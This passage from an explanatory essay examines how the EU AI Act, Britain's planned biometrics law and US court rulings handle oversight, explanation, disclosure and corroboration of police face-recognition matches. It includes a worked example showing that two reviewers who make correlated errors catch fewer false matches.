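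None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes face searches, and the later one to AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

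### What Articles 13 and 14 ask for

Article 13 requires a supplier to ensure that its customer, such as a police force, can interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that affect that accuracy and, when appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people. A police force buying the Cognitec algorithm under these rules could reasonably expect to read in the manual that false matches were far more common for Black women.

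Suppliers don't have to provide a heat map or a reason for each match. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a supplier whose system returns only a score may have nothing to describe. The instructions go to the organization, so a detective who receives a name from another unit may never see them.

Article 14 lists what the design must enable people to do when they oversee the system in use. The Act doesn't prescribe a screen design, so the right-hand column below is only one reading of what the list could mean for a police search.

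| What Article 14 asks that overseers can do | What a search screen could provide |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits | The size of the gallery, whether the search used a threshold, and the error rate on images this blurred |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A first judgement of the faces, recorded before the score appears |
| Interpret the output correctly | The score beside its threshold, with a note that it isn't a probability |
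| Disregard or override the output | A "none of these" button as easy to reach as "confirm" |
| Intervene or stop the system | For live cameras, a way to suspend alerts when too many are false |

A supplier could meet a loose reading of the second row by printing a warning, but a warning didn't protect the students in Fysh and Bindemann's experiments. A police force would learn more from the hidden test cases that White and colleagues suggest.

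The force must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act sets no minimum score on a face-matching test. A training certificate is poor evidence that someone can match faces accurately, since accuracy among Australian passport officers was unrelated to training or experience.

### Would two reviewers be independent?

For remote identification, Article 14(5) adds that nobody may act on a match unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons". Both must have the competence, training and authority to check the match. However, EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum wherever lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Most official face searches happen in these fields, so how widely the rule applies will depend on what each country decides.

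The Act's preamble allows the operator to be one of the two people and suggests that a log of their separate checks could be enough. It doesn't define "separately", so two officers at different desks might meet the requirement by each pressing "confirm" after seeing the same photographs with the same score of 0.93.

Two reviewers are statistically independent if one's mistake on a candidate doesn't make the other's more likely. Suppose each reviewer accepts 25 of every 100 false candidates. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept only about 6 of the 100, so the second check would remove three-quarters of the errors. Now suppose 20 of the candidates are close lookalikes, and each reviewer accepts 90 percent of those and 8.75 percent of the other 80. Each still accepts 25 in total, but both accept about 17 of the same people, so the second check removes only about a third of the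 errors.

A shared score would probably make this worse, because lookalikes are the strangers who score highest. Hiding the score and the first reviewer's answer from the second reviewer would remove that influence, but the same pair of photographs could still fool both of them. To prevent that, the second reviewer needs something the first didn't have, such as another picture of the candidate.

Requiring two confirmations also loses some correct matches. If each reviewer independently rejects 10 percent of them, 19 percent fail to get both confirmations.

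The Act's logging rule may help more than its requirement for a second reviewer. Under Article 12, a remote identification system must record when someone used it, which database it searched, the image that led to a match, and who verified the result. The detectives in Fargo didn't have the image that led to their match, and nobody knows who ran the search that returned Kimberlee Williams's name.

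### A right to an explanation

Under Article 86, a person who has been matched can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision that an organization based on a high-risk system's output. The explanations must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

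This right is useful because it concerns the decision rather than the network. Someone in Robert Dillon's position could learn that a search of a grainy image had returned several people and that an officer had picked one of them. An arrested person can dispute that account much more easily than a map of the nose and eyes.

However, EU or national law can restrict this right, and criminal investigations are an obvious place to do so. The right also applies only after a decision, and a person who doesn't know that police used a face search is unlikely to ask about it.

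The best argument for requiring explanations is that they make an organization commit to reasons that someone else can check. A written account can reveal, for example, that the officer had no evidence besides the match. The argument is weaker if the law requires reasons for the score itself. Suppliers could comply by adding a heat map or a fluent paragraph, whether or not it accurately showed how the system produced the score or helped anyone reject a lookalike. A badly drafted requirement could therefore make false matches more persuasive.

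### Britain's plan

Britain is outside the EU and has no specific law on police face recognition. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* describes the present rules as a patchwork of common law, data protection and human rights legislation. The *Bridges* judgement, which applied these rules, made a police force responsible for checking its software for bias.

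On November 4, 2026, the government promised a statute. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes specific powers and obligations for police and other public bodies, and a single independent body to oversee them. Its companion announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), adds that forces may use only technology that has passed rigorous independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. The oversight body could ask a court to stop a force from using a system, and ministers would consult it on a binding code of practice.

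The announcement is much firmer about testing than about the person who checks the match. It mentions human review only by quoting Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who expects "a real police officer" to make the final decision. It contains no government commitment to having an officer decide, or to explaining a match to the operator or the person arrested.

As Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster oversees police use of both technologies. He welcomed the plan on November 17 but found that it lacked detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks who will judge whether each application works and how national technical and operational standards will emerge. He also reports seeing forces run live deployments differently. He doesn't raise explanation or the review of individual matches either.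 His earlier submission, the *BSCC Response to Home Office Consultation*, argued that voluntary standards can't be relied on to protect human rights.

The police inspectors found that some investigators acted on possible matches without enough further enquiries. Bias tests are necessary, but they wouldn't have fixed this, because an algorithm with equal error rates for every group still returns photographs of strangers from a gallery of 19 million. The code of practice could include the rules that matter most to operators, such as the minimum image quality and what an investigator must check before an arrest.

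Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, makes a sensible case for putting general principles in the statute and detailed rules in secondary laws and codes, because Parliament can't rewrite a statute every time the technology changes. This approach means that nobody can yet tell how strict the British rules will be. Gikay, who opposes bans on police face recognition, also wants a single place where affected people can complain and seek redress.

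### What can a defendant find out?

American courts have addressed the subject in individual prosecutions. An important early ruling is *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), from the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey. In November 2019, a man with a handgun stole $8,950 from a store in West New York, New Jersey. Detectives sent a still from the security footage to a state intelligence center, where an investigator found no match and offered to try again with a better image. Instead, the detectives sent the raw footage to the New York City police. A detective there chose a new still, ran another search and offered Arteaga as a "possible match". Two store employees then picked him from photo line-ups.

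Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that police had little other evidence and that Arteaga said he had never been to New Jersey. His lawyers asked for 13 items, including the software's name and error rates, every edited version of the probe image, the candidate list, the analyst's notes and the source code. Prosecutors supplied some notes and the top ten candidates with their scores. The trial judge denied the rest, reasoning that the search had produced "nothing more than a photograph" and that the witnesses had provided the reason for the arrest.

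The appeal judges reversed that decision and ordered disclosure of everything on the list. They pointed out that if the match was wrong, the robber wasn't in the line-up. The defense therefore needed the details to challenge the identifications and the investigation, and to find other possible suspects. A defense expert had explained why the software's design and training data mattered, and the prosecution hadn't argued that it couldn't get the information.

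One of the 13 requests shows how hard it can be to know what to ask for. Arteaga's lawyers wanted a list of the measurements and "nodal points" that the system used, with the weight of each. The judges' account of the technology also describes software that measures the peaks and valleys of a face. If the New York police used a modern neural network, the list the lawyers wanted does not exist. The source code might not help much either, because a network stores what it has learned in millions of adjustable values, not in the code that runs it. The defense might learn more by running its own test searches with blurred photographs of people it could already identify.

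Three years later, in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), the New Jersey Supreme Court narrowed the ruling. The case concerned a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2021. A confidential informant, who hadn't seen the shooting, recognized a man in footage from nearby as "Fat Daddy" and gave police his Instagram name. An officer ran a face-recognition search with the profile photograph and reported a "positive match" for Miles. The records prosecutors handed over seem to come from two searches. In one, the top five results were all pictures of Miles, and in the other, he ranked eighth out of ten. The state police had no record of either search, and the public defender's office said it was unclear where the results had come from.

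The court unanimously rejected the 13-item list as a fixed rule. Prosecutors in this case must disclose which tools the police used, including the software's version and measures of its performance, the database and the operator. They must also disclose how the police used them, including the original probe image, any edited copies and the matching photographs. The judges wrote that this would be the minimum for a fair trial in most cases. If the prosecution has good reason to keep the source code secret, a defendant who wants it must first show a particular need for it. Miles's lawyer admitted not knowing whether the code would help.

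That seems about right for face recognition. Even the state's attorney general, who opposed wider disclosure, accepted that prosecutors should provide basic facts about the image and the results. These facts are easy to provide, and anybody can understand the difference between a "positive match" and a candidate ranked eighth. They partly meet Morrison and colleagues' demand for evidence about performance. The court mentioned publicly available documents on error rates, but those may describe sharp photographs rather than the image in the case.

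Disclosure has two other weaknesses. It usually comes after the arrest, when the defendant may already have spent months in jail, and it depends on the defense knowing that police ran a face-recognition search. In an Ohio murder case, police applied for a warrant to search Qeyeon Tolbert's home without telling the judge that they had relied on face recognition, according to the ACLU of Ohio. The trial judge excluded what police found there, and prosecutors appealed.

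### Requiring evidence from outside the system

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, went further and held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio, is suing Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the city of Florence who had him arrested for check fraud after a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when Osorio showed that he hadn't been at the bank when someone presented the check.

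Kilmer claimed immunity from the suit, arguing that he had broken no clearly established law, but the judge denied it at this stage. The judge also saw good reason to believe that no court would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he arrived at Osorio's name. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. The ruling lets the case proceed but doesn't decide whether Osorio's account is true, and it doesn't bind other courts.

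Florence's police policy already treated face matches only as leads, according to Osorio's complaint. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) likewise warns that a face search doesn't by itself justify an arrest or a search warrant. Because of the ruling, an officer who ignores such a policy may now have to pay damages. New Jersey lawmakers are considering limits on the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

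The EU has a similar rule alongside its explanation duties. Under Article 5 of the AI Act, police may not use a live face match as the sole basis for a decision that harms someone's legal position. Article 5 has applied since February 2025, and Article 26 will extend the ban to searches of recorded footage when the Act's duties for high-risk systems begin.

This strategy works for any algorithm, including untested ones, and a judge can enforce it by reading the warrant application. It also addresses a problem in the known wrongful arrests, where police had often skipped ordinary checks such as finding out where the suspect was that day. It could delay the arrest of a dangerous person after a very strong match, but police can still investigate the match at once, and phone or travel records may quickly confirm or rule out the suspect.

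It is hard to decide what counts as independent. Thames Valley Police defended Alvi Choudhury's arrest by citing the officers' comparison of the photographs, but the officers compared the same two faces as the software. A witness's choice from a line-up seems more independent, but courts and campaigners disagree about it. The judges in Arteaga's case held that the reason police put someone in a line-up has no bearing on whether the line-up is suggestive, and they allowed the employees' identifications as evidence. In a brief for Porcha Woodruff's case, the ACLU (2024) argued that an identification based solely on a face search is inherently suggestive.

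The New Jersey judges were testing whether the line-up was fair, meaning that the suspect did not stand out from the other people in it. A fair line-up can still add little evidence. Suppose that when images are as poor as the one in a case, 5 percent of candidates are the right person. If a witness is 1.5 times as likely to pick the candidate when he is guilty as when he is an innocent lookalike, the choice raises the probability of guilt only to about 7 percent. Phone records that are 100 times as likely if he is guilty would raise it from 5 percent to 84 percent.
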